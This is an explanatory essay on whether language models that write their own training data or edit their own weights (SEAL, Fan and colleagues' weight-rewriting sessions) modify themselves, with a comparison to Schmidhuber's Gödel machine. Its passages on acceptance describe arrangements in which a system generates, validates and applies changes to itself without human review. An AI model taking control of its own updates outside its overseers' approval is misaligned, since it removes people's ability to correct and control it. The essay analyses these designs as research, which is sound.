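# Whether generating one's own training data counts as genuine self-modification

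## What would it mean for a language model to modify itself?

Self-modifying code alters its own instructions while it runs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, traces this old idea to programmers who used it in place of conditional branching. It is harder to say what self-modification means for a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, because its behavior depends mostly on billions of numbers set during training and only slightly on instructions that a programmer wrote. In recent years several research groups have let language models write the text for their own further training, and have called the result self-adaptation, self-editing or self-improvement. Whether such a model modifies itself depends on what belongs to the "self" and on what kind of change is enough.

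An experiment in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty. The researchers gave a model a short passage and asked it to list several implications. If the passage said that a bridge opened to cars in 1931 and closed to them in 1987, the model might write that the bridge carried cars for 56 years, or that nobody could legally drive across it in 1990. A training program then adjusted the model to make it more likely to produce those sentences. Afterwards, the researchers asked the adjusted model questions about the passage without showing it the passage. If it answered more of them correctly than before, the training had stored some of the passage's information in the model.

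We can defensibly say either that the model changed itself or that the researchers changed it. The model wrote the sentences, and other sentences would have left it in a different state. But the researchers chose the passage, wrote the request, built the training program and set the questions, and without their program the sentences would have changed nothing. To choose between these answers, we need to define some terms.

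### How training changes a model

A language model is a neural network, a very large formula that takes in text and gives a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its *weights* are the numbers in the formula that training changes. Its *architecture* is the fixed structure that determines how the numbers combine, and therefore which functions the network can compute. Changing a weight alters which of those functions the network computes, while adding a layer alters the set of functions it can compute.

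Training needs a score, and the *loss* supplies one. It measures how far the model's output is from the training data, and training lowers it. For a language model the usual loss on a text $D$ with tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ is

$$L(\theta; D) = -\sum_{s} \log p_\theta(y_s \mid y_{<s}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $p_\theta(y_s \mid y_{<s})$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token that the model thought certain adds nothing to the loss. A token to which it gave a probability of 1% adds about 4.6.

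The *gradient* of the loss, written $\nabla_\theta L$, is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry tells how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. The *optimizer* is the rule that turns the gradient into a change of the weights. The simplest such rule, gradient descent, takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta; D).$$

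Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes training as a cycle of two passes. In the forward pass, the network makes predictions for a batch of examples and the program adds up the loss. In the backward pass, or backpropagation, the program works out whether to raise or lower each weight. The learning rate, $\eta$, sets the size of the step. It is a *hyperparameter*, like the batch size and the number of passes over the data (epochs). IBM's *What is learning rate in machine learning?* describes hyperparameters as external rules configured by the people responsible for training. People normally choose all of them, but in some self-training experiments the model chooses a few.

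A network with a single weight illustrates which parts of training the data controls. Suppose the weight is $w = 1$, the network predicts $wx$, and the loss is the squared error. The training data hold one example, $x = 2$ with the right answer 6. The prediction is 2, the loss is 16 and the gradient is −16, so with a learning rate of 0.05 the weight rises to 1.8 and the prediction to 3.6. If the right answer is changed to −2 and everything else stays the same, the gradient becomes +16 and the weight falls to 0.2. Whoever writes the data therefore determines which way the weight moves and strongly influences how far. But they cannot, by writing data alone, replace the squared error with another loss, change the update rule, or add a second weight.

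*Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data, as in the bridge example. It requires text for the model to imitate. Reinforcement learning requires only a numerical *reward*. The model produces an output, some procedure assigns the reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. Zweiger and colleagues use both methods. They call the text a model writes for its own training a *self-edit*, and fine-tuning on one self-edit the *inner update*. This update happens inside an *outer loop*, in which the developers' program tests the fine-tuned model on questions, rewards the self-edits that raised its score, and trains the model to write more like them.

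Learning with two such loops is usually called *meta-learning*, or learning to learn. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, describes an inner algorithm that solves a task and an outer algorithm that updates the inner one to improve it by some further measure, such as learning speed. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) quotes an older definition by Schaul and Schmidhuber, in which a meta-learning algorithm uses experience to change aspects of a learning algorithm so that the changed learner gains more from additional experience. Zweiger and colleagues count their method as meta-learning, and it fits both definitions. But this does little to show that the method is self-modification, because the survey's definition could include even a random search over hyperparameters, which does not modify itself in any interesting sense.

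### The published definitions

The term "self-modification" has no agreed meaning, and published uses vary widely. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, uses it for a modest kind of change. He ranks self-changing software on three levels. The lowest is self-modification, in which a program changes how its code looks, as some computer viruses do to escape detection, but keeps the same underlying algorithm. The second is self-improvement, in which software tunes itself but is unlikely to become fundamentally more capable. The highest is *recursive self-improvement*, in which a system also gets better at improving itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, adopt these levels and place virtually all current language models on the second. They distinguish the second level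 from the third by whether the improvement mechanism has itself improved.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, set the bar much higher. An ordinary network controls its activations, the temporary values that it computes while it runs. Its weights change only when a fixed learning algorithm such as backpropagation changes them. Part of how the network learns is thus fixed, and a researcher has to define it. In a *self-referential* network, all of these variables come under the network's own control. Kirsch and Schmidhuber write this as

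$$\phi \leftarrow g_\phi(x),$$

where $x$ is the input and $\phi$ collects every variable in the network: weights, memory and outputs. The values that decide what the next change will be are the same values that the change replaces. The formula for gradient descent also has $\theta$ on both sides, but there the loss, the learning rate and the instruction to step downhill all come from outside the network. Even the stricter definition leaves something alone, since the wiring of $g$ is not one of the variables in $\phi$. Control of every variable is less than control of every part.

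Another way to define self-modification is to list what an agent might change. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, name five things:

- the update algorithm, including the optimizer, the stopping rule and schedules of hyperparameters;
- the representation, meaning the family of functions from which the learner picks;
- the architecture, meaning the wiring and the flow of information;
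- the computing substrate, meaning the kind of machine and memory on which everything runs;
- the rule that selects, orders and accepts changes, which they call metacognitive.

Wang and colleagues give the example of a learner that fits polynomials to data. Swapping one optimizer for another changes how it searches the same set of curves, while raising the degree of the polynomial lets it fit curves it could not fit before. The difference matters to them because their theorems concern the conditions under which a self-modifying learner can still generalize from limited data.

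The list includes neither weights nor training text. Classical learning theory already allows a learner's parameters to adapt while its learning mechanism stays fixed, so on this scheme a model whose weights change under a fixed optimizer is simply learning. But a model that picks its own learning rate has modified the first item on the list. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), by the same three researchers, defines self-modification as an agent's ability to alter the components that govern its own learning and decision-making. It names five: representation, update algorithm, decisions about which edits to accept, internal memory, and the interface through which the agent receives reward. The list is therefore not settled, since this version replaces architecture and substrate with memory and the reward interface.

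*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (Cheong, Cong and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-edit as any executable update procedure that specifies how a system should change itself so that its future version does better at a given task. In principle, this could be arbitrary code, such as code that gathers data for a weight update or rewrites the *scaffold* (the prompts, tools and program code around the model). In the paper's much narrower experiments, the model chooses training data and some hyperparameters, and a fixed operation, ordinary next-token training, uses these to update the weights.

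The two uses of "self-edit" are easy to confuse. Zweiger and colleagues mean what the model writes. Cheong and colleagues mean the whole procedure that acts on it, including developers' decisions such as whether to add the original passage to the training data. A self-edit in this broader sense can be the joint work of the model and its developers, and readers can't tell from the term alone how much of it came from the model.

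Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, look instead at the standard that defines "better". They surveyed 1,250 papers and drew one main line through them. *Bounded self-refinement* improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator, such as a test suite or a set of questions with known answers. *Open-ended recursive self-improvement* also changes the criteria or the machinery of improvement, and has no fixed external anchor. By their account nearly all of the surveyed work is bounded. (One annotator, working largely with keyword rules, sorted the papers, so the proportion is approximate.)

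Chen and colleagues' distinction between bounded and open-ended systems combines how deeply a system can modify itself with who judges the outcome, but these can vary independently. For example, a system might rewrite its own optimizer while outsiders keep scoring it with the same exam. It would count as open-ended because it changes how it improves, but also as bounded because its evaluator is external and fixed.

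### Four questions in place of one

Much of the disagreement arises because definitions of self-modification combine four questions: whether the system's own output caused the change (origin), whether the change lasts (persistence), whether it affects the part of the system that makes changes (reach), and who decides whether to accept it (acceptance).

As for **origin**, the model's output is a cause of the change, since training on different sentences about the bridge would produce different weights. But the same is true of a chatbot whose old conversations are used to train its next version, and few people would call that self-modification. Zweiger's model comes somewhat closer, because the outer loop trains it to write text *for* its effect on the weights. Even so, the inner update is the same computation whoever wrote the text. Zweiger and colleagues point out that the roles could be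 split between a teacher model that writes the edits and a separate student model that receives them.

Another question is which model counts as the self. Cheong and colleagues apply the update to a clone of the model that proposed it. Yampolskiy noticed a similar puzzle with software that rewrites most of its source code from one generation to the next. He suggested that such software might be more accurately described as building a different system that better achieves the same goals.

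Persistence separates a changed model from a changed answer. Chen and colleagues order the methods that work during deployment by how long their effects last: a revised answer lasts only for the episode, a weight update made at test time lasts for a session, and changes to the scaffold can accumulate indefinitely. Fine-tuned weights last as long as somebody keeps the file. Zweiger and colleagues don't keep them in their outer loop. Each round of training returns to the weights from before the inner update, and the fine-tuned copy is used only to score the self-edit.

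Self-modification need not involve a change of weights, though. Kirsch and Schmidhuber observe that a network with frozen weights can still modify itself through its memory, because what it stores now affects how it handles later inputs, including what it will store next. They prove that for every self-referential network, there is a sufficiently large network with memory that gives the same outputs. This second network keeps the first network's variables in its memory and updates them there step by step. Whether a weight or a stored value changed therefore need not matter to behavior within a session, but it does matter once the session ends and someone clears the memory.

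Language models differ most from the textbook picture in their **reach**. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes systems that improve their own prompts using search code written by human researchers. This code stays fixed while the agent learns, which limits how the prompt can improve. Yampolskiy calls such arrangements *non-recursive optimization*, meaning that one component optimizes a different one. He takes the term from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of self-improving AI.

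A fine-tuned language model fits that description only partly. The inner update changes the same weights that would generate the next self-edit if the developers kept the update. Training on a passage about a bridge, for example, may slightly alter how the model draws implications from the next passage. The update therefore changes the model that generates the training text, but not the loss, the optimizer or the outer loop. Whether it changes "the part that makes changes" depends on which of these the phrase refers to.

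In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 27 billion weights a programming session in which it could read and overwrite those weights, but blocked every call that would compute a gradient or run an optimizer. The model wrote short programs that changed the weights directly. Its best edit raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 unseen mathematics problems. The model was therefore doing the optimizer's job, which a self-edit in Zweiger's sense cannot do. However, the researchers' software blocked edits to the input and output layers, and every session started from the original weights, so no edited model went on to edit itself.

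**Acceptance** concerns the last step. Chen and colleagues distinguish three arrangements: a person reviews each change; changes are judged using an automatic signal, while people audit the results and control deployment; or the system generates, validates and applies its changes without human review. The rule that accepts edits, fifth on Wang and colleagues' 2025 list, is also part of this step. In the bridge example, the developers' questions determine which self-edits earn a reward. Cheong and colleagues had another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, grade the answers, but chose the grader and the questions themselves.

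Fan and colleagues' procedure combines the arrangements. In the sessions that produced the largest gain, the researchers' software ran a test that people had designed once on each finished edit, using practice problems that the model could not otherwise use. The model then used the result to make the final decision about whether to submit the edit or withdraw it. It withdrew in five of the first eight sessions.

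A model may be able to change much of itself without controlling which changes are accepted. A company could let a model rewrite its own optimizer but require an engineer to approve every new version. Conversely, it could let a model approve its own changes without review because the model can change only a prompt.

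## How does SEAL turn a model's own text into weight updates?

SEAL (Self-Adapting LLMs) is the method behind the bridge example. Zweiger and colleagues developed it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and presented it at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. They write that SEAL uses a model's output to "parameterize and control its own adaptation process". How much control the model has depends on which steps it carries out and which steps the researchers' program carries out, so this section follows a single self-edit from start to finish.

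### From a passage to a reward

Each example in SEAL's training pairs a context, $C$, with a task, $\tau$. The context is what the model reads, such as the passage about the bridge. The task is a later test, such as five questions about the bridge with their correct answers. The model doesn't see the task when it writes its own training text.

The researchers' prompt contains the passage and asks for "a list of implications derived directly or indirectly from the content". The model's reply is the self-edit, $SE$. Their program splits the reply at the line breaks, so that each implication becomes a short training document of its own, and adds the original passage. Then comes the inner update,

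$$\theta' = \mathrm{SFT}(\theta, SE),$$

where $\theta'$ stands for the updated weights and SFT for supervised fine-tuning. The program goes through the documents ten times and takes one gradient step per document, so a self-edit with fifteen implications leads to about 160 steps.

To save computing time, the program uses a cheap form of fine-tuning called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves each of the original weight matrices $W$ as it was and trains a correction to it:

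$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

Here $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. If $W$ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA with $r = 32$ adjusts 256,000. The factor $\alpha$ scales the correction.

In the passage experiment, the researchers, not the model, chose all of these settings. They picked the learning rate, the number of passes, the batch size, $r$ and $\alpha$ from a grid of 200 combinations. Cheong and colleagues later reused the same values in their own experiments.

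Finally, the program asks the updated model the questions without showing it the passage, and GPT-4.1, a larger model made by OpenAI, marks each answer as right or wrong. In its simplest form, the reward is

$$r(SE, \tau, \theta) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \theta' \text{ does better on } \tau \text{ than } \theta, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

### Why the reward depends on the current weights

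The reward for a self-edit depends on $\theta$, which is unusual. When developers use reinforcement learning to teach a model arithmetic, a correct answer earns the same reward whichever model gave it. But the same self-edit could earn a reward of 1 with one model and 0 with another, because training on the date the bridge closed doesn't help a model that already knows it.

Because the outer loop keeps changing the model, a self-edit that helped an earlier version may not help the current one, so the researchers can't reuse old scored examples. In every round, the current model has to write new self-edits, and the program has to test them on copies of that model. The model also can't look at its own weights when it writes. It reads only the passage, and it learns what kind of text works on a model like itself only from the rewards.

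SEAL's reward is slow to compute because each self-edit requires fine-tuning and testing an entire model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. By comparison, a reward based on human preferences usually takes one pass through a model, and a program can often check a mathematical answer by simple text matching.

### The outer loop

The outer loop uses an existing method called ReST-EM, which repeatedly samples several outputs, tests them, and fine-tunes the model on those that did well. Zweiger and colleagues chose it after two more elaborate reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, made training unstable.

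In each round of the passage experiment, the model writes five self-edits for each of 50 passages. Because fine-tuning involves some randomness, the program tests every self-edit three times and averages the scores. These 750 inner updates take about six hours on two high-end graphics processors. The program then keeps the best self-edit for each passage and fine-tunes the model on those 50, each paired with the prompt that led to it.

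This selection rule differs slightly from the reward formula. Suppose the model answers one of the five bridge questions correctly before any update, and its five self-edits lead to one, two, one, four and two correct answers. Under the formula, the three self-edits that improved the score would each get a reward of 1. In practice, the program keeps only the one that led to four correct answers. Because it keeps exactly one self-edit per passage, it would also keep one for a passage where none of them helped.

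It may seem odd to call this reinforcement learning when the last step is ordinary fine-tuning, but a short derivation shows why the two coincide. The outer loop tries to raise the expected reward,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(C,\tau)}\Big[\sum_{SE} p_\theta(SE \mid C)\; r(SE, \tau, \theta)\Big],$$

where $p_\theta(SE \mid C)$ is the probability that the model writes this self-edit when it reads this context. The weights appear twice in the formula, once in the probability and once in the reward. By the product rule, the gradient therefore has two terms:

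$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{(C,\tau)}\Big[\sum_{SE} r\,\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(SE \mid C) \;+\; \sum_{SE} p_\theta(SE \mid C)\,\nabla_\theta\, r\Big].$$

Following the first term makes successful self-edits more likely. Following the second would move the weights to a place from which the same self-edits work better. SEAL drops the second term and treats the reward as a constant, since a reward that jumps between 0 and 1 after a whole run of fine-tuning and testing gives no usable gradient. With $N$ contexts and $M$ self-edits for each, the program can estimate what is left as

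$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i,\,j} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(SE_{ij} \mid C_i)\; r_{ij}.$$

Self-edits with a reward of 0 drop out of this sum. The remaining terms equal the gradient of the usual fine-tuning loss on the self-edits with a reward of 1, up to sign and scale. Fine-tuning the model on those self-edits is therefore an approximate way to raise the expected reward.

In MIT News' *Teaching large language models to absorb new knowledge*, Zweiger said he hopes the model will learn to make "the best kind of study sheet". SEAL's outer loop does train the model to write better study sheets, but because of the missing term, it does not directly train the model to learn more from a given sheet. Since the model uses the same weights to write and to learn, it may also become a better or worse learner, but only as a side effect.

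### Which change lasts

In the two rounds of the passage experiment, the program made 1,500 inner updates to score self-edits and discarded every update. The lasting changes came from a fine-tuning run at the end of each round. Each run went through 50 self-edits twice in batches of ten, for ten gradient steps per run and twenty in the entire outer loop.

The two kinds of fine-tuning use the same text for different purposes. In the inner update, the model trains on "the bridge carried cars for 56 years" as a standalone statement, which makes it more likely to say correctly how long the bridge was in use. The program then discards this update. In the outer loop, the model trains on the whole list as a reply to the prompt, which makes it more likely to write similar lists about other passages. The developers' rule for picking the best of five determines what kind of list it learns to write.

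When the researchers later test the model on new passages, the updated weights $\theta'$ are the product and no longer just a means of scoring. A user could keep them, so Zweiger and colleagues have some reason to call SEAL's weight updates persistent. But in their main test, the program resets the model to the same starting weights for each new passage, so to succeed, an update only has to last until the model has answered about five questions.

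### The passage experiment

The passages and questions come from SQuAD, a reading test from Stanford University with over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles. Normally a model can read the passage when it answers, but here it had to rely on its weights. The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, because it understands these passages well when it can read them but can't reliably answer the questions without them. The test used 200 passages that had not appeared in the outer loop, with 974 questions about them.

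The version of the paper from June 2025 gives these percentages of correct answers:

| Training before the questions | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and the model's own implications, without the outer loop | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and implications by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| The passage and the model's own implications, after the outer loop (SEAL) | 47.0 | 43.8 |

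Training on a single passage alone improved the model's score by only 0.8 percentage points. Also training on implications the model had written from the passage added 6.2 points, before any reinforcement learning. The outer loop of reinforcement learning added another 7.3. Nearly half of SEAL's advantage over training on the passage alone therefore came from asking the model to restate and extend the passage.

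SEAL's lead over the text written by GPT-4.1 is only 0.7 points, or about seven of the 974 questions, so it is safer to call the two equally good. That is still a respectable result for a much smaller model, but it also suggests that the text need not come from the model that trains on it.

In the test with 200 passages, the model wrote five self-edits for each passage, and the program pooled them for a single training run. The updated model then answered all 974 questions. This is harder than the single-passage test because what the model learns from one passage can interfere with what it learns from another. The same unchanged model wrote all of the self-edits before training began, so the test does not involve a chain of self-modifications. When the researchers instead applied self-edits one after another and kept each update, the model's accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined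 but did not collapse.

The results for 200 passages may have changed since June. According to VentureBeat's *Self-improving language models are becoming reality with MIT's updated SEAL*, the researchers later released a considerably expanded version of the paper. VentureBeat's single-passage figures match those from June. But SLT Creative's *Self-Adapting Language Models (SEAL)* (2025), a summary updated in October, lists 58.2% for SEAL and 59.4% for GPT-4.1's text in the 200-passage test, which would reverse their order. SLT Creative is a secondary source and doesn't explain the difference, so its numbers need some caution. If they are right, the claim that SEAL beats a much larger model's text rests on those seven questions in the single-passage test.

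According to one reader's notes on the revised paper by Zweiger and colleagues, SEAL did worse on single passages than a method called Generative Adapter in another comparison, reported in the appendix. Generative Adapter uses a separately trained network to turn a passage directly into a weight update, without self-written text. If the notes are accurate, self-written text is not the most effective known way to get a single passage into a model's weights.

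### How much did the prompt do?

The researchers also tried four other prompts, and the results make it harder to say how much of the improvement came from the model. The prompts asked for a "long" list of implications, a "very long" list of implications, a few different rewrites of the passage, and questions and answers.

| What the prompt asks for | Before the outer loop | After one round | After two rounds |
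|---|---|---|---|
| Implications | 39.7 | 43.7 | 47.0 |
| A long list of implications | 49.3 | 52.4 | 51.8 |
| A very long list of implications | 45.0 | 51.5 | 52.1 |
| Rewritten versions of the passage | 49.4 | 55.3 | 55.6 |
| Questions and answers | 37.3 | 42.8 | 48.7 |

When a person added the word "long" to the prompt, the score rose from 39.7% to 49.3%. With the original prompt, two rounds of the outer reinforcement learning loop, which used 1,500 inner updates, raised it only to 47.0%.

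The two results may partly have the same cause. In the one example the researchers print in full, the self-edits became longer and more detailed from round to round, and some of what the model learned may simply have been to write more. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because the outer loop also raised the scores for the other prompts. The researchers report a gain of roughly 6 to 11 points for every prompt, but their own figures support this for only four of the five. The prompt for a long list gained only 2.5 points over two rounds and lost a little in the second.

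The researchers also found that each further round of training brought smaller gains. They think the model quickly settles on a style that breaks a passage down into simple facts that are easy to learn. Jyothish Pari, who led the work with Zweiger, told VentureBeat that larger models write more useful self-edits, but that the team had not yet tested whether the skill transfers to entirely new domains or other architectures.

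### The puzzle experiment

In the second experiment, the model chooses how to train but writes no training text. The experiment uses puzzles from ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle has a few pairs of colored grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver must apply the same rule to a new grid. The context $C$ is the set of example pairs, and the task $\tau$ is the new grid with its correct solution.

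The model was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about one billion weights and no special training on ARC. Before it attempts a puzzle, a program fine-tunes it on that puzzle's example pairs, a technique called test-time training. A few pairs make a very small training set, so the program can generate more by altering them, for instance by rotating the grids. The self-edit is a short form that controls this process. The model fills in:

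- yes or no for each of four ways of generating more examples, which the form calls basic, size, chain and repeat;
- whether the loss covers all tokens or only those of the output grid;
- the learning rate;
- the number of epochs.

The choice of tokens gives the model a small influence on the loss. We can write the loss from the previous section with a switch $m_s$ for each token:

$$L(\theta; D) = -\sum_s m_s \log p_\theta(y_s \mid y_{<s}).$$

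If the model chooses all tokens, every $m_s$ is 1. If it chooses only the output, $m_s$ is 0 for all other tokens, and errors on those no longer count. The model can't set $m_s$ in any other pattern or replace the logarithm, but it can freely pick the learning rate and the number of epochs. By Wang and colleagues' 2025 list, the model therefore changes part of its update algorithm in this experiment, which it never does in the passage experiment.

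The outer loop ran once, on 11 puzzles. The model filled in the form 15 times for each puzzle, and a form earned a reward of 1 if the fine-tuned model then solved the puzzle. The program threw out any form that led to more than 375 training steps, so the developers were selecting for short training runs as well as for success. The program then fine-tuned the model on the remaining successful forms.

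The researchers then tested the model on eight other puzzles, with five forms for each, and counted how many of the 40 forms led to a correct solution. With the example pairs in its prompt and no weight update, the model solved none of the puzzles. Forms it filled in before the outer loop succeeded 20% of the time, and those it filled in afterward succeeded 72.5% of the time (29 of 40). A configuration designed by people reached 100%.

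These percentages are weak evidence about performance on ARC as a whole. The researchers picked only puzzles that this small model can solve after test-time training with good settings, and they explicitly filtered the eight test puzzles for this. That was a reasonable way to study the choice of settings separately from the model's general ability at such puzzles, but it means the 100% follows almost directly from the selection. With only eight test puzzles, each one also accounts for 12.5 percentage points.

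It is also unclear what the model learned. "Self-Adapting Language Models" lists a single set of values for the human-designed configuration, with a learning rate of 0.0001, two epochs and a batch size of two. If one set of values works for all eight puzzles, a model could score well by finding similar values and writing them down every time, without adapting them to the puzzle. The jump from 20% to 72.5% is therefore good evidence that the outer loop taught the model to choose better settings, but weak evidence that the model can work out what a particular puzzle requires.

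### Who decides what

In one SEAL experiment the model wrote its own training text, and in the other it chose the training settings. Descriptions of SEAL often combine the two, though neither experiment did. MIT News, for instance, reports that the model can select its synthetic data, its learning rate and the number of training iterations, which is true only of the framework as a whole. The model also couldn't change the code that trains it in either experiment, although VentureBeat quotes the co-founder of a marketing company who announced that MIT had built an AI that can "rewrite its own code".

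Cheong and colleagues describe a SEAL self-edit as text the model writes to fill in a fixed, human-designed template. In their own experiments, the model writes the template too. The SEAL model also cannot decline to train, since the program runs an inner update whatever the self-edit contains. SEAL does not learn when to update its weights, though Zweiger and Pari's team imagine a later system that would, perhaps updating in the middle of a chain of reasoning.

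The reward is the part that would be hardest to hand over. SEAL needs a set of questions with known answers for every passage in the outer loop, which rules out training it on ordinary text that comes without questions. The researchers suggest that the model could write its own questions while it still has the passage in front of it. Pari also mentioned to VentureBeat the possibility of variants that learn reward functions as well as training data. Either change would give the model a part in judging its own updates. In the published experiments, the division of labor is as follows:

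| | Passages (SQuAD) | Puzzles (ARC) |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and starting weights | Developers | Developers |
| Optimizer | Developers | Developers |
| Formula for the loss | Developers | Developers |
| Tokens that the loss covers | Developers | Model, from two options |
| Learning rate | Developers | Model |
| Number of epochs | Developers | Model, with a limit on total steps during the outer loop |
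| Batch size and LoRA settings | Developers | Developers |
| Training text | Model writes it; developers add the passage | Developers' program generates it; model switches four methods on or off |
| Prompt or form for the self-edit | Developers | Developers |
| Tasks and correct answers | Developers, from SQuAD | Developers, from ARC |
| Reward | Developers | Developers |
| Rule for keeping self-edits | Developers: the best of five for each passage | Developers: all that solve the puzzle within the step limit |
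| Decision to train | Developers | Developers |

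## What could a Gödel machine rewrite, and what stayed fixed?

SEAL's developers kept control of the optimizer, the reward and the rule for accepting self-edits. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that could in principle rewrite all of its own software, including the parts that find and approve rewrites. Its one initial restriction is that it must prove mathematically that a rewrite is useful before carrying it out. Schmidhuber named the design after Kurt Gödel, the logician who in 1931 constructed formulas that refer to themselves.

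The Gödel machine is a mathematical design that doesn't need to be trained as a language model does. It is a useful comparison because no part of its software is permanently off limits. But people choose its initial assumptions and goal, which determine the rewrites it can make.

### The initial software

The machine has a single life of $T$ time steps, or cycles. Its memory at any moment is a string of bits, the state $s$. Part of that string, $p$, is the software. At the start, $p$ contains a problem solver and a proof searcher. The problem solver acts in the environment and could be any ordinary learning algorithm, such as one that steers a robot. The proof searcher looks for useful rewrites of $p$, including the searcher's own code.

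"Useful" refers to a utility function that the designers supply. Schmidhuber's typical example is

$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\Big[\sum_{\tau = \text{time}}^{T} r(\tau) \;\Big|\; s, Env\Big],$$

the total reward $r$ that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life, given its memory $s$ and the state of its environment, $Env$. The symbol $\mu$ stands for the probabilities with which the environment reacts. The designers need not know $\mu$ itself, only a set of possibilities that contains it. They could also choose a different goal, such as the best worst-case result.

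To prove anything about utility, the searcher needs axioms, statements that it may use without proof. Schmidhuber lists six kinds:

- hardware axioms, which describe how each instruction changes the memory from one cycle to the next;
- reward axioms, which give the cost of instructions and actions and the value of certain inputs (for example, that the total reward rises by 3 whenever a particular input reads "11");
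- environment axioms, which state what the designers know about how the environment reacts;
- the standard axioms of arithmetic, probability and the handling of strings;
- initial state axioms, which describe the machine's own starting software bit by bit;
- utility axioms, which state $u$.

Programmers can write a program that prints its own text, and the initial state axioms use the same trick to give the software a complete description of itself. The searcher can therefore prove statements about itself, including how long it will take to find something.

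### From a candidate rewrite to its execution

The searcher tests small programs that Schmidhuber calls proof techniques. Each can write a proof line by line, and can also write a candidate program, *switchprog*, that would rewrite $p$ if the machine ran it. One successful search goes as follows.

1. The searcher gives every proof technique $w$ a share of its time in proportion to a probability $P(w)$, which is higher for shorter programs. In phase $i$, it runs each technique with a probability of at least $2^{-i}$ for up to $2^i P(w)$ steps. A technique with a probability of 1/8 gets one step in phase 3 and 128 steps in phase 10.
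2. The technique puts a candidate into *switchprog* and extends the proof. It can quote an axiom, apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, or record the current contents of some part of the machine's memory as a fact. No instruction lets it add an unjustified line, so a completed proof needs no separate check for errors.
3. The technique calls a routine named *check*, which tests whether the last line of the proof has the form of the *target theorem*.
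4. If it does, and if enough time remains, *check* changes a single bit of memory, *switchbit*, from 0 to 1. It waits until the moment named in the theorem has passed and then hands control to *switchprog*.
5. *Switchprog* runs. It can replace all of $p$, including the proof searcher and *check*.

The target theorem compares two futures that differ at first only in that one bit:

$$u\big[s(t_1) \oplus (\textit{switchbit}(t_1) = 1),\, Env(t_1)\big] > u\big[s(t_1) \oplus (\textit{switchbit}(t_1) = 0),\, Env(t_1)\big].$$

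The symbol $\oplus$ means "with this bit set to this value". On the left, the machine runs *switchprog*, while on the right it keeps its current software and goes on searching. The time $t_1$ is slightly in the future because checking the proof and switching take time.

### Why each rewrite competes with all later ones

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem shows that a Gödel machine will not miss a better rewrite by accepting the first improvement it finds, provided that its utility function can be stated formally and its axioms are consistent. If the machine carries out a rewrite after proving the target theorem, then starting that rewrite has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The proof is short because the target theorem's value for waiting already includes everything the searcher might find later.

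Suppose, for example, that the machine has 1,000 cycles left and earns one unit of reward per cycle. It finds a rewrite that would double its reward but delete the proof searcher. If the machine kept the searcher, it would find a rewrite worth three units per cycle after another 100 cycles. Switching now would earn 2,000 units, while waiting would earn 100 + 900 × 3 = 2,800. The target theorem is false for the first rewrite, so a machine with true axioms can't prove it and won't switch. If the better rewrite were 600 cycles away, waiting would earn only 600 + 400 × 3 = 1,800 units, and the machine could switch as soon as it had proved the theorem.

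The machine might also find a version of the first rewrite that leaves the searcher in place. If the better rewrite is 100 cycles away, this version would earn 200 units before the searcher finds the better one and 2,700 afterwards. The total of 2,900 is more than the machine would earn by waiting, so it could accept the modest rewrite now and the better one later.

The comparison also covers how a rewrite would affect the machine's ability to make further rewrites, so Schmidhuber concludes that the machine needs no separate level for learning to learn, or for learning to learn to learn. SEAL's test is much narrower, because it doesn't measure whether an update makes the model better or worse at writing its next self-edit.

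"Globally optimal" is a weaker claim than it sounds because, as Schmidhuber states, the optimality is relative to the initial proof searcher the designers choose. If that searcher would never find an excellent rewrite, or would find it only in the machine's last few cycles, that rewrite barely affects the comparison between switching now and continuing to search.

Even if the axioms are consistent, they can be wrong about the world. If the designers' axioms overstate a robot's battery life, the machine may correctly prove from them that a rewrite is useful and then run out of power. Schmidhuber acknowledges that physical hardware makes errors, and suggests that a realistic Gödel machine would prove only that statements hold with a certain probability. But it would still need correct axioms about those probabilities.

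### A small rewrite

Schmidhuber expects limited rewrites to be easier to prove useful than total ones. His example of an easy case is doubling the speed of one subroutine of the proof searcher. Suppose the old subroutine takes 1,000 cycles per call, while a new version takes 500 and always returns the same result. Installing it costs 20,000 cycles. In general, replacing a subroutine that takes $a$ cycles with one that takes $b$ saves time if

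$$n(a - b) > c,$$

where $n$ is the number of remaining calls and $c$ is the cost of the switch. Here the machine recovers the cost after 40 calls. If it will make 10,000 more calls, it gains nearly 5 million cycles.

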